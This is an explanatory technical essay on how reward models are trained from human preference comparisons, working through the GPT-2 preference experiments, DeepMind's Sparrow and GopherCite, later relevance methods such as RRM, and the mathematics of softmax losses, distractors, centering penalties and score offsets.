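The clearest successes came from two tasks in which GPT-2 continued a passage from a book. Each passage was 32 to 64 tokens long, and the model added 24 more. One task asked for positive and happy continuations, and the other asked for vividly descriptive ones. Labelers hired through Scale AI read four continuations and picked the best. The researchers trained the reward model on 5,000 such comparisons in batches of 8, or only 625 updates, and then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to write continuations that the reward model scored higher.

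The researchers tested the results on 1,024 new passages, with three labelers voting on each. The labelers preferred the trained model to the original GPT-2 on 88% of passages for positive writing and 86% for descriptive writing. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the same labelers had supplied the training data. The paper calls this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it shows that the model learned the labelers' choices but doesn't show that those choices matched what the researchers wanted.

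A second comparison is stronger evidence for using human choices. The researchers also trained a model to score well on an automatic classifier, which had been trained on Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices in 77% of cases. Even 5,000 choices on the actual task were more useful than a classifier built for a related one, probably because positive product reviews are a poor guide to happy fiction.

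Using more than 5,000 comparisons made little difference. Models trained on 5,000 won 48% and 47% of the time against models trained on 20,000, and quality dropped only with fewer than 5,000. These figures have no error bars because the researchers had no estimate of how much results would vary between training runs. In another test, a program replaced the labelers and always picked the continuation that the review classifier scored highest. The method then needed 20,000 to 60,000 choices to do almost as well as training on the classifier's scores directly. Labelers may therefore prefer a model's writing long before its reward model has learned all the details of a scoring function.

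The reward model learned from inconsistent labels, but the paper contradicts itself about the agreement rates. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and hired labelers. A table in the appendix gives those figures for pairs of labelers, and reports 44% and 38% for researchers and labelers. The table is probably more reliable because it separates the kinds of pairs and includes margins of error.

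The egg example has a similar amount of disagreement. If two raters chose independently with probabilities of 0.570, 0.256, 0.127 and 0.047, they would pick the same reply 41% of the time. Predictions this cautious are therefore reasonable for the kind of data that Ziegler and colleagues collected. A reward model that gave most winners a 95% chance would greatly overstate how much the labelers agreed.

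### Sparrow's reward model

For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues used the same loss with a network about 90 times larger, starting from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. They froze the bottom 64 layers and trained the top 16 along with the new linear layer. They trained two preference reward models, one on all the comparisons and one only on replies without evidence, because using both improved performance.

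Most of the network was frozen to save memory. Reinforcement learning for Sparrow needed five models at once: the model in training, the original language model and three reward models. Five separate 80-layer networks would require storing 400 layers. Because the bottom 64 layers are identical in every model, all five can share one copy. Each model also needs its own 16 top layers, which brings the total to 144.

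Ziegler and colleagues had tried without success to train a single network as both the reward model and the text generator, with both tasks changing the same weights. The generated texts far outnumbered the human labels, so the network had to go through the labels many times to keep up its performance as a reward model, and it overfitted. Sparrow avoids this conflict because its shared layers never change.

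Most of the other settings follow the 2019 experiment. DeepMind used the Adam optimiser, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Each update used a batch of 8 examples, and training made one pass through the data. DeepMind did not use dropout, which reduces overfitting by switching off random parts of the network during training. The learning rate, which sets the overall size of the updates, rose steadily from zero to a maximum and then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that value. DeepMind chose the maximum and the length of the schedule by testing different values on comparisons held back from training.

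### Why training stops after one pass

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Language models often have many more parameters than there are human choices to learn from, so after a few epochs a reward model can memorise which reply won each comparison without learning much about what makes replies good. Ziegler and colleagues trained for a single epoch for this reason, and Lambert says this is still the most common practice.

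The loss makes repeated passes over the data risky. A single label gives A a target of 1, even if 43% of raters would have chosen something else. After the first update, A's gradient is smaller but still negative, so each further pass would raise A's score again. The loss from this comparison reaches zero only if the gap between A and its rivals becomes infinite. On the first pass, the network can lower its loss on comparisons it hasn't seen only by learning patterns that apply across comparisons, and conflicting choices in similar dialogues limit the gaps between scores. On later passes, it can learn the peculiarities of each comparison and widen every gap. The scores then become overconfident, so a response that should have a 75% chance of winning may get a score gap that implies a chance closer to 95%.

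Ziegler and colleagues kept to one epoch even when new labels arrived during their summarization experiments. They retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting from the original language model with a new random last layer and making one pass over all the labels collected so far. Continuing to train the previous reward model on the whole collection each time would have repeated the oldest labels up to 20 times.

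But one epoch is a rule of thumb, and the best number depends on how quickly the network learns. Zhang and colleagues trained their reward model for five epochs because their optimiser, a version of ordinary gradient descent, was slower than Adam. Sparrow's appendix is inconsistent about the rule reward model, which learned from yes-or-no labels instead of comparisons. The general settings give one epoch for both types of reward model, but a later passage gives six for the rule model.

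The network can see the same reply more than once even in a single epoch. Lambert notes that developers can turn raters' ranking of several replies to one prompt into many pairs, and that a reward model can overfit if those pairs are scattered through the training data. Sparrow's data had some of this repetition because DeepMind split its larger comparisons into pairs, and the winning reply appeared in every pair from its comparison.

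## How Sparrow's comparisons became training examples

Besides splitting Sparrow's larger comparisons, Glaese and colleagues added replies from unrelated dialogues and made extra examples out of unfinished replies.

### The comparisons

The preference reward model was trained on 73,273 comparisons. Almost a third of them came from GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system that answers single questions and supports each answer with a word-for-word quote from a web page.

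| Type of comparison | Comparisons | Triples from each | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 replies, without evidence | 6,094 | 1 | 6,094 |
| 2 replies, evidence optional | 5,083 | 1 | 5,083 |
| 3 replies, evidence optional | 6,034 | 2 | 12,068 |
| 4 replies, evidence optional | 32,405 | 3 | 97,215 |
| 5 replies, evidence optional | 245 | 4 | 980 |
| GopherCite, 2 replies, both with evidence | 23,412 | 1 | 23,412 |
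| Total | 73,273 | | 144,852 |

A triple is a training example with three replies: the winner, one loser and a distractor from another dialogue. The last two columns assume that Glaese and colleagues counted whole comparisons, before splitting them into triples. If so, four-reply comparisons make up 44% of the comparisons but 67% of the triples, while GopherCite's share falls from 32% of the comparisons to 16% of the triples.

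In the standard design, two of the four replies cite web evidence and two do not, so the winner is paired with one reply of its own kind and two of the other. Two thirds of the resulting pairs therefore compare a reply that has evidence with one that lacks it, which provides many examples for learning when to search. The design seems to have worked, since Sparrow agreed with raters about 90% of the time on whether to show evidence in a test on 631 turns. Glaese and colleagues consider this a particularly strong result because the training used only preference data.

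### Splitting a comparison into triples

In the egg example, the rater chose A, a full answer, over B ("Six to ten minutes"), C ("Until it's done") and D, a remark about protein. Suppose the distractor, X, is "Canberra is the capital of Australia." The comparison becomes three triples:

- A, B and X
- A, C and X
- A, D and X

A wins all three, and B, C and D never meet one another.

The paper's appendix describes the training in two ways that don't quite match. The loss formula puts every candidate in a comparison, typically two to five, into one softmax, but the description of the data just below it refers to the triples. If the network received triples, each softmax covered only three scores, however many replies the rater saw. This reading seems more likely because the description of the data is more specific about what went into training, but Glaese and colleagues don't reconcile the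 two.

The choice affects how strongly the distractor influences training. Suppose A, B, C and D keep their earlier scores of 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.3, and X has a score of −2. A single softmax over all five gives X a probability of 0.023, which is also the size of the downward push on its score. In the three triples, X is compared with fewer replies and gets probabilities of 0.027, 0.032 and 0.036. These pushes add up to 0.096, about four times the push from the single softmax. The upward push on A grows by only about half, from 0.443 to 0.647. Splitting therefore devotes a larger share of the training to distinguishing relevant replies from irrelevant ones, and a smaller share to distinguishing good replies from mediocre ones.

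Ties don't fit the triples, because a tie has no best reply. The loss for a tie has a uniform target. If that target covered all three replies in a triple, the distractor would get a third of it, and the network would learn that a remark about Canberra answers the egg question as well as the two real answers do. DeepMind presumably gave the distractor a target of zero or left it out, but the paper doesn't specify which.

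### What the distractor teaches

Replies in an ordinary comparison all respond to the same context, so most of them are at least roughly on topic. A reward model could therefore predict many of the raters' choices from the replies alone, for example by favouring longer and more fluent ones. It would then give a high score to a polished paragraph about the wrong subject, and reinforcement learning might train the dialogue model to write such paragraphs.

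The distractor makes this shortcut fail. Glaese and colleagues drew distractors at random from the rest of the preference data, so a distractor may well have won the comparison it came from. The network has to give the sentence about Canberra a high score after a question about Australia and a low score after a question about eggs, which it can do only by using the context.

As a side effect, a distractor never wins. An ordinary weak reply sometimes wins because raters disagree, and those wins limit how far its score can fall, but X has no such limit. In the triple with A and B, X's probability is 0.027 at a score of −2 and 0.001 at a score of −5. The choice loss pushes X's score down less as the score falls, but the push never reaches zero or reverses, so this loss alone sets no lower bound. The centering penalty doesn't set one either, because it acts only on the sum of the scores, and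 X's score can keep falling as long as the other scores rise to match.

The gap between the scores of A and X also doesn't estimate how often people would prefer A, as an Elo gap usually does, because no rater compared the two. It depends instead on how well the network learned to recognise irrelevance before training stopped.

A triple also has only one winner, so the network learns from it that A beats X but not that B beats X, because B and X are both losers. It can still learn this indirectly if terse but correct answers like B win other comparisons. Replies like D are on topic but almost never win, so training does little to distinguish them from complete non sequiturs.

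Random distractors are probably quite easy to spot. Training on the remark about Canberra doesn't teach the network to mark down instructions for frying an egg, a more realistic mistake. Some distractors may even be good replies, since "Could you tell me a bit more?" fits many dialogues. It may be useful to discourage vague all-purpose replies, but labelling this one a loser also discourages sensible requests for clarification. Glaese and colleagues added distractors to help the model penalise off-topic answers, but they give no results for a model trained without them.

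### Later methods for teaching relevance

A Google DeepMind paper, *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), offers better evidence for the idea. It argues that ordinary preference data cannot always show whether a reply won because it suited the prompt or because of a feature unrelated to the prompt. If 80% of winning replies are longer than their rivals, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by always choosing the longer reply.

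Their remedy is to shuffle the dataset twice, which gives each prompt four foreign replies beside its own two. Three rules then supply the labels:

1. Between the prompt's two own replies, the rater's choice wins.
2. Either of the prompt's own replies beats any foreign one.
3. Two foreign replies tie.

Each original pair can yield 14 new ones, eight under the second rule and six under the third. Both rules add comparisons that Sparrow's triples lack. From the second, the reward model learns that even the rejected reply is better than an irrelevant one. This assumes that the rejected reply is acceptable, which Liu and colleagues justify by noting that a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. From the third, the reward model learns that a long, neatly formatted reply on the wrong subject is no better than a short one on the wrong subject.

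The added data raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better of two replies, from 80.61% to 84.15%. Liu and colleagues also used each reward model to train a chatbot. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a chatbot's answers with those of a fixed baseline model and adjusts for length, the win rate rose from 33.46% to 52.49%. These gains are substantial, but they reflect all the added data together. The reward model behind the accuracy figures also differs from Sparrow's, because it takes both replies as input at once and predicts the winner without scoring either. The results therefore suggest that Sparrow's distractors were a sensible idea, but they don't show how much the distractors helped.

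Developers can also choose the bad replies more deliberately. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) trains a reward model to separate fitting replies from five kinds of bad ones, given the dialogue history. The five kinds came from an analysis of 200 logged conversations between people and bots, and they include replies that are incoherent, that aren't fluent, or that misunderstand the user. Random distractors are usually fluent and coherent, so they can't teach a model about most of these failures.

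Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, don't use constructed losing replies. They train a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the reply. If the reconstruction is poor, the reply probably has little to do with the prompt. They then multiply the difference between the two replies' reconstruction errors by a constant and add it to the score difference in the pairwise loss. The reward model has to learn a wider score gap when the chosen reply fits the prompt better than the rejected one, and the example has less influence when the chosen reply fits worse. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 83.22% to 86.83%.

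Experiments by Lu and colleagues showed that relevance is a poor measure of quality. The decoder could tell an original reply from a stylistic rewrite 87.7% of the time, but it did no better than chance at telling replies that people chose from ones they rejected. Safe refusals also looked off topic, since a refusal to explain how to pick a lock may contain little about locks. The researchers therefore switch off the extra term when the chosen reply's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than a threshold.

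### Examples that stop before the answer

When Sparrow uses evidence, it writes a search query, a program fetches a passage from the web, and Sparrow writes an answer based on the passage. The reward model scores the query, passage and answer together as one candidate. DeepMind removed searches made in earlier turns from the reward model's context.

For each triple in which any reply used evidence, Glaese and colleagues made two more triples. One cuts the evidence-based replies off after the search query, and the other cuts them off after the search result. Suppose a user asks who won last night's match, and a rater prefers an answer based on a web page to an answer from memory. In the first additional triple, the search query alone, such as "match result last night", is preferred to the complete answer from memory. In the second, the query followed by the retrieved passage is preferred to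 that same answer.

These examples train the reward model to predict whether an answer will be good before it is written. The model can then score a search query without the answer, which DeepMind needed because reinforcement learning treated writing a query as a separate step. The examples also show when searching is worthwhile. If the user had asked "How are you?" and the rater had preferred a direct reply, the search query would have lost the comparison.

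The labels for unfinished replies are noisier than those for complete ones because they also depend on what Sparrow wrote afterwards. For example, a good query can lose because Sparrow later misread the passage. With enough examples, some of this noise should average out. The extra triples could nearly triple the number of training examples from the 144,900 that splitting alone produces.

### The supported-and-plausible loss

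DeepMind used the raters' judgements of plausibility and evidence in a second loss. The same final embedding that produces the score also feeds a small classifier, which predicts whether a reply with evidence is both supported and plausible. Leaving out the centering penalty, the combined loss is

α × classification loss + (1 − α) × softmax preference loss

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the network would learn only from choices, and at 1 only from the judgements of evidence. Glaese and colleagues don't give the value they used.

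The classifier has its own last layer, so a "supported" label can affect a reply's score only through the embedding that the classifier shares with the scoring layer. Suppose Sparrow gives the height of the Eiffel Tower correctly but quotes a passage about its construction date, and a rater chooses another reply. The label "plausible but not supported" identifies the fault, which the choice alone doesn't, so the network can learn to represent the mismatch between claim and quote. The scoring layer can then use that information wherever it helps to predict choices.

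Glaese and colleagues write that this loss and the special treatment of comparisons in which every reply was bad both improved preference modelling, but they give no figures for either. They evaluated the rule reward model more thoroughly, plotting its performance against the amount of training data and comparing two designs.

### What came from GopherCite

The classification loss came from GopherCite, which Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. They trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on 33,242 pairs of answers, averaging the pairwise loss and the classification loss, which corresponds to an α of 0.5. They gave the reward model the quote but not the page it came from, so that it had the same information as the raters.

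A program built and labeled 5,817 of those pairs using FEVER, a collection of claims that people had checked against Wikipedia. Some pairs compared the answers "yes" and "no" to the same claim, with the same quote beside both. Others gave the same answer twice, once with the real quote and once with a fake one made of random sentences. The fake quotes work much like Sparrow's distractors, since a program can label the answers that use them as losers without a rater. When the researchers rated 50 of the constructed pairs themselves, they agreed with the automatic labels 87% of the time.

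Sparrow reused 23,412 of GopherCite's comparisons. Dropping all the constructed pairs would have left 27,425, so DeepMind must have left out some human ratings too. Glaese and colleagues don't explain how they chose the comparisons.

GopherCite's raters also had a different task, which was to judge answers to single questions. They were instructed to prefer an answer that was both supported and plausible over one that wasn't, and shorter evidence also counted in an answer's favour. The raters were selected more strictly too. They had to match the researchers' preferences at least 85% of the time, and only 24 of the first 100 candidates passed.

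Menick and colleagues reduced repeated ratings of a pair to the majority vote, which increases the implied score gap between the two answers. If 70% of raters prefer one answer, single votes imply a gap of 0.85. The majority of three votes would favour that answer 78% of the time, which implies a gap of 1.29. Sparrow's reward model had to fit both single votes and majority votes on one scale.

There is much better data on GopherCite's reward model than on Sparrow's. GopherCite can generate many answers and show the one its reward model scores highest. Menick and colleagues measured how often raters found that answer both supported and plausible. They used 115 questions from Natural Questions, which mostly have short factual answers, and 121 from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

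| Questions | How GopherCite was trained | First answer | Highest-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Imitating good answers | 50.4% | 80.0% (of 64) |
| Natural Questions | Reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 74.8% (of 64) |
| ELI5 | Imitating good answers | 36.4% | 57.9% (of 64) |
| ELI5 | Reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 66.9% (of 16) |

The margins of error are 6 to 8 percentage points, so the gains from choosing by score are real. The ELI5 results are the stronger evidence because new raters judged them, while the Natural Questions raters came from the same pool that had supplied the training data.

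Menick and colleagues also used the scores to decide when GopherCite should decline to answer. They set one threshold for all questions, and the system replied "I don't know" whenever its best answer scored below it. When it attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5 were supported and plausible. It is somewhat surprising that a single threshold worked this well, because the pairwise loss compares only answers to the same question and so doesn't make scores comparable across questions. The classification loss may have helped, since it uses a separate label for each answer, but Menick and colleagues didn't test this.

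A supported answer can still be false. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer as supported and plausible. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 59.3% of its answers were supported and plausible, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative. Sparrow's classification loss trains on the same kind of label, so it can teach the network to check whether a quote supports a claim, but not whether the quote is true.

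### Two preference models

DeepMind trained one of its two preference models only on replies without evidence, and that model had much less training data than the other. Only 6,094 comparisons contained no evidence. Splitting the mixed comparisons would also have produced some pairs without evidence, but Glaese and colleagues don't specify whether they used those pairs.

The Sparrow paper gives no numbers for the gain from using two models, and it expresses hope that more data will make a single model sufficient. The gain may arise because the full dataset contains so many pairs in which only one response has evidence. A network trained on it may learn a lot about when evidence helps and less about what makes one casual reply better than another.

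### What the raters' agreement implies

A simple calculation turns the raters' 67% agreement on the best of three replies into a score gap. Suppose all comparisons were alike, with one favourite that each rater picks with probability p and two other replies that are equally popular. Two raters pick the same reply with probability

p² + 2 × ((1 − p)/2)²

This equals 0.67 when p is about 0.81. Each of the other two replies then has a probability of about 0.10, so the odds between the preferred reply and either of the others are about 8.4 to 1. That is a score gap of about 2.1, or 370 Elo points. Even a perfect reward model would mispredict a rater's choice about one time in five.

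Real comparisons vary, and very different mixtures can produce the same agreement. If raters were unanimous on half the comparisons and picked at random on the other half, they would also agree 67% of the time. The right gap would then be very large for the first half and zero for the second, so a gap of 2.1 would be wrong for every comparison.

The figure is also slightly ambiguous. Glaese and colleagues describe it as agreement "expressed as accuracy", which could mean how often a rater matched the consensus choice rather than another rater's choice. In that case p would be 0.67, and the gap would be only 1.4, or about 240 Elo points.

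The 67% agreement rate and the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44 both come from an evaluation that compared one reply from the model under test with two from untrained baselines. If the two figures describe the same choices, raters would have agreed 41% of the time by chance, compared with 33% if the three models had been equally popular. Raters therefore seem to have favoured one of the models overall, which made agreement easier. Comparisons between samples from the same model were probably harder to agree on, and the typical gap in those comparisons was probably smaller than 2.1.

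## Centering: where the zero of the scale comes from

Raters' choices determine the difference between two replies' scores, but not where the zero of the scale lies. A difference of 2.1 could come from scores of 2.1 and 0, or from scores of 102.1 and 100. DeepMind set Sparrow's zero in two ways. It used a centering penalty to pull the scores in each comparison toward a sum of 0, and it added an imaginary reply with a score of 0 to the comparison when a rater marked every real reply as bad.

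### A free constant for every context

Suppose a reward model adds the same number c to every score in a comparison. Each exponential becomes

exp(r_i + c) = exp(c) × exp(r_i)

The softmax divides one of these terms by the sum of them all, and exp(c) is a factor of both:

exp(c) × exp(r_i) / (exp(c) × sum of exp(r_j)) = exp(r_i) / (sum of exp(r_j))

The factor cancels, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same whatever c is.

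The constant can also differ from one dialogue to the next, because each softmax covers replies to only one context. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write it as C(x), a number that depends on the prompt x. A reward model could add 50 to every reply to the egg question and subtract 20 from every reply to a question about Australia's capital without changing its loss. The irrelevant remark about protein would then score far higher than the correct answer "Canberra".

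Distractors don't solve this problem. When the sentence about Canberra serves as a distractor for the egg question, the network scores it as a response to that question, so the score includes the egg question's constant. A real network is unlikely to produce offsets as large as 50 and −20, since the same weights score every dialogue, but the choice loss doesn't penalize the offsets it does produce.

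An offset can't change which of several replies to one context scores highest. It matters when a program combines scores from different contexts, as reinforcement learning does, or from different reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues needed to do the latter. They trained groups of five reward models and combined the five scores for each reply, in the hope that one model's mistake would not decide the result. One of their methods was to take the median. A small example with three models shows how offsets can spoil it:

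| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Model 2 | −4 | −5 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Median | 0 | 1 |

Two of the three models score A one point above B, and Model 3 scores B one point above A. The median score is still higher for B, because Model 3's offset lies between the other two. If each model's two scores summed to zero, the scores for A would be 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and A would have the higher median. A also has the higher average in the original table, since each offset adds the same amount to both replies.

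Eisenstein and colleagues point out that reward models trained on labels for single replies, such as whether a reply is toxic, don't have this free constant. Sparrow's rule reward model is one example.

### What the penalty does to a single comparison

The centering penalty is βS², where S is the sum of all the scores in a comparison and β sets the penalty's strength. Its derivative with respect to any one score is 2βS, which is the same for every reply.

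By contrast, the gradients of the choice loss sum to 0 in every comparison, including ties, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged.

In the egg example, the scores 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.3 already sum to zero. Suppose the reward model had added 10 to each, β is 0.01, and the rater chooses A.

| Reply | Score | Gradient of the choice loss | Gradient of the penalty | Total |
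|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.2 | −0.430 | 0.800 | 0.370 |
| B | 10.4 | 0.256 | 0.800 | 1.056 |
| C | 9.7 | 0.127 | 0.800 | 0.927 |
| D | 8.7 | 0.047 | 0.800 | 0.847 |

If training could change the scores directly, a step of size 1 would lower all four, including the winner's. The penalty alone would lower the average from 10 to 9.2, without affecting how the gaps between scores change. Each further step would reduce the average by 8%, so it would be below 0.1 after 56 steps.

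For free scores like these, the choice loss changes only the differences between scores, and the penalty changes only their average. The two never conflict, because scores with any set of differences can average zero. β affects how quickly the average reaches zero but not its final value.

The penalty squares the sum of the scores, so it moves their average toward zero without shrinking the gaps between them. A penalty on the sum of squares would shrink the gaps too. For scores of 5 and −5, the penalty is 0, although the sum of squares is 50.

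### Why a network mixes the two effects

A network can't change its scores one at a time, and shared weights mix the two effects. Consider a toy reward model that computes its score from a single feature h, such as the completeness of the answer:

r = wh + c

Let w = 1 and c = 3, with h = 2 for a full answer and h = 1 for a terse one. The scores are 5 and 4, which sum to 9. With β = 0.01 and a step size of 1, one step on the penalty alone reduces w to 0.46 and c to 2.64. The new scores are 3.56 and 3.10. The average falls as intended, but the gap also shrinks from 1 to 0.46, and the predicted chance that the full answer wins drops from 73% to 61%.

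The choice loss can also raise the average score. If the rater picks the full answer, a step on the choice loss alone raises w by 0.27, which raises the full answer's score by 0.54 and the terse answer's by 0.27.

With enough training, w could reach the value that gives the right gap, and c could remove the offset. A large network has many more weights for adjusting both, so the interference is probably milder than in the toy model. But training usually stops after one pass through the data, which may be too early for both the gap and the offset to be correct.

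The penalty also conflicts with the preference loss in a way that longer training would not remove. Suppose raters compare three replies to the same question in all three possible pairs, and the better reply always wins. By symmetry, the best-fitting scores have the form x, 0 and −x. They average zero, but the sums of the three pairs are x, 0 and −x, so the penalty is zero only if x is zero. The penalty therefore shrinks the gaps between the scores. Without it, x would grow as long as training continued, while with β at 0.01 it would stop at about 2.9. Something similar should happen when different pairs contain similar replies rather than the same ones, because the network gives similar replies similar scores.

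All three of Sparrow's triples from the egg comparison contain A and the distractor, so the three sums can all be zero only if B, C and D have the same score. The penalty therefore pulls the score of a terse but correct answer toward that of a remark about protein. The pull is weak if β is small, but Glaese and colleagues don't give its value. If all the replies in a comparison were instead put in a single softmax, the penalty would not favour equal scores for the three losers.

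### When the rater rejects every reply

A rater who only picks the best reply can't indicate that all the replies are bad. If every answer about the egg gave a dangerously wrong temperature, the rater could still pick the least dangerous one, and training would raise its score.

When a Sparrow rater marked every reply as bad, Glaese and colleagues calculated the loss as though the comparison included the phantom option, with its score of 0. They don't say which option counts as the winner, but it is presumably the phantom, because they describe the aim in the main text as making the scores of such replies negative. If one of the real replies won instead, the loss would push that reply's score up.

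On this reading, the loss is minus the log of the phantom's probability. The exponential of 0 is 1, so

loss = ln(1 + sum of exp(r_j))

The exponentials in the egg example add up to 5.83. The phantom therefore has a probability of 1/6.83, or 0.147, and the loss is 1.92. The gradients are 0.486 for A, 0.219 for B, 0.109 for C and 0.040 for D. All are positive, so training lowers all four scores, with the largest push on the reply the model rated highest.

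Adding a constant to the real scores now changes the loss, because the phantom's score is fixed. If all four scores were 10 points higher, the phantom's probability would be about 8 in a million and the loss would be 11.8. These rejections are the only part of the preference loss that reflects absolute quality, because ordinary choices and ties only compare replies with one another.

When the phantom wins a comparison, the preference loss keeps falling as the bad replies' scores fall, however low they already are. With four equally bad replies, the phantom's probability reaches 50% when each scores −1.4 and 95% when each scores −4.3. The centering penalty, if DeepMind applied it to these comparisons too, pulls the sum of the bad scores back toward zero. For four equal replies and no distractor, the loss and the penalty balance at a score of about −1.5 if β is 0.01, and at about −0.24 if β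 is 0.1. A stronger penalty therefore makes it harder for the reward model to learn that a whole set of replies is bad.

### The option of choosing nothing

Economists deal with a similar problem when they model what people buy. A shopper who looks at four brands of cereal may leave with none of them, so the model includes an option of buying nothing and fixes its value at 0. Otherwise the formula is the softmax:

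P(i) = exp(r_i) / (1 + sum of exp(r_j))

In these models, every choice includes the option of buying nothing, which has a score of 0. When someone buys a cereal, its score rises relative to 0 as well as to the other brands' scores. When someone buys nothing, all the cereals' scores fall. The data therefore determine where the zero lies on the scale. If a shop sells only one cereal and half of the shoppers buy it, the cereal's score is 0.

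Sparrow includes the phantom only when the rater rejects every reply, so the phantom never loses. In the egg example, the reward model's probabilities for the four replies already add up to 1. Adding the 0.147 probability of rejecting them all brings the total to 1.147, so the phantom's probability can't be an estimate of how often raters reject all the replies. It works more like a penalty for high scores in comparisons where the rater rejects every reply.

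DeepMind could have included the phantom in every comparison where raters could reject all the replies. With the egg scores, an ordinary choice would then push the four scores up by a combined 0.147, and a rejection would push them down by a combined 0.853. These pushes would balance if raters rejected all the replies in 14.7% of such comparisons, which is the phantom's predicted probability. The overall level of the scores would then reflect how often raters found nothing acceptable, which would reduce the need for a centering penalty.

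The drawback is that marking every reply as bad is an absolute judgement. Raters may disagree about what counts as "bad", and their standards may change as the replies improve. If the phantom were present in every choice, a change in standards would move the zero for all replies. In Sparrow's version, such a change directly affects only the comparisons in which raters rejected every reply.

### What a score of zero means in Sparrow

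Glaese and colleagues describe the phantom's score as "equivalent to the expected mean reward". This suggests that 0 is the score of an average reply, and that the replies in a rejected comparison should all score below average. But this mean includes the distractors, which can distort it considerably.

If training brings the sum of a triple's scores to zero and the distractor scores −6, the two real replies must sum to 6, so they average 3. A reply that scores 0 would then lose to the average on-topic reply about 95% of the time. If the comparison were kept whole rather than split into triples, with four real replies and one distractor at −6, the real replies would average 1.5.

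A positive score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a reply is better than average, or even acceptable. When the phantom pushes bad replies below 0, they may end up far below ordinary replies. That could be reasonable, since replies that a rater rejected outright probably belong somewhere between an ordinary reply and a non sequitur.

These figures are only illustrative. DeepMind published neither β nor the typical score of a distractor, and with a very weak penalty the sums might not get close to zero. The effect would also depend on how long training runs, because the distractor's score keeps falling and the penalty raises the real replies' scores to compensate. A score of 0 would therefore correspond to a worse and worse on-topic reply as training continued.

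Consistent with this account, Sparrow's reranking formula uses an average reply score measured on held-out data rather than a fixed value of 0.

### Setting the zero after training

Developers can also train the reward model without a penalty, measure its average score on a reference set of replies, and subtract that average from all its scores. A score of 0 then represents the average for that reference set.

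Ziegler and colleagues used text from the original language model as the reference set. They adjusted the scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on that text, so a score of 0 meant as good as the original model's average output. They did this to keep the scale consistent during training. They repeatedly retrained the reward model from a new random last layer, and each version could otherwise have had a different zero and spread.

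Setting the variance to 1 also changes the unit. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2, the adjustment halves every gap. Two replies scored 7 and 5 have a gap of 2, which implies an 88% chance that the first wins. After the adjustment the gap is 1, and the logistic function gives 73%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap no longer gives the correct Elo win probability unless someone records the standard deviation and multiplies the gap by it.

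OpenAI's later projects set the zero by human writing. In its 2020 work on summarization, the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and for InstructGPT, the demonstrations written by labelers did. Both projects only shifted the scores, so the differences between scores did not change. This zero is much easier to interpret than Sparrow's, because a positive average for a model's replies suggests that the reward model rates them above typical human writing.

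All these methods subtract a single number, so they can't remove a different offset for each context. If the offset is 10 for one question and −10 for another, the average may already be zero and the subtraction would change nothing. Subtracting the score of a reference reply to the same context cancels that context's offset exactly. But the scores would then depend on the quality of the reference, so an excellent reference would make every other reply to the question look poor.

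The centering penalty acts on every context in the training data, and the network may also learn to remove the offsets of similar contexts. Eisenstein and colleagues used the two-reply version, which adds the square of r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) to the loss with a small positive weight, where y⁺ is the chosen reply and y⁻ the rejected one. TRL, an open-source library for training language models, offers the same penalty as an option.

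The formula in Eisenstein and colleagues' paper has a sign error, like the missing minus signs in the Sparrow and GPT-2 papers. It adds the penalty to a log-likelihood, which training should maximise. Maximising the formula as printed would push the sums away from zero, and the objective would have no maximum because adding an ever larger constant to both scores would keep increasing it. The surrounding text describes a pull toward zero, so the error is presumably only in the printed formula.

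| Method | Replies with an average score of about 0 | Offsets between contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | The original model's output | Remain, in a new unit |
| OpenAI's 2020 summarization work | Reference summaries | Remain |
| InstructGPT | Labelers' demonstrations | Remain |
| Glaese and colleagues | Each comparison, including its distractor | Shrink |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Each pair of replies | Shrink |

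Forcing every context to the same average can also make scores misleading. Suppose a model answers simple cooking questions well and tax questions badly. A perfectly centered reward model would give both sets of replies an average score of 0. The raters' choices don't show which set is better, so the penalty discards no information from them. But a reader could easily mistake a score of 1 on a tax question for a sign of a good answer.

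### Centered scores can still grow without limit

The centering penalty does not stop the two scores from growing apart. Scores of t and −t sum to zero, so the penalty is zero for every value of t. If the first reply won, the pairwise loss is ln(1 + exp(−2t)), which falls from 0.127 when t is 1 to 0.018 when t is 2 and about 0.00005 when t is 5.

A whole dataset can also have no finite set of scores that minimizes the loss. If a reward model scores the winner above the loser in every training pair, doubling all its scores doubles every gap and lowers every loss, and tripling them lowers the losses further. Requiring each pair's scores to sum to zero doesn't prevent this, because they still sum to zero after doubling.

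Mistakes and disagreements normally limit this growth. Suppose a reward model scores the preferred response higher by 1 in nine of ten pairs and lower by 1 in the tenth. Scaling up the scores reduces the loss on the nine pairs and increases it on the tenth. Multiplying by ln 9, about 2.2, minimises the total loss, because each gap then implies odds of 9 to 1, which matches nine correct pairs out of ten. The limit disappears if the network memorises the tenth pair.

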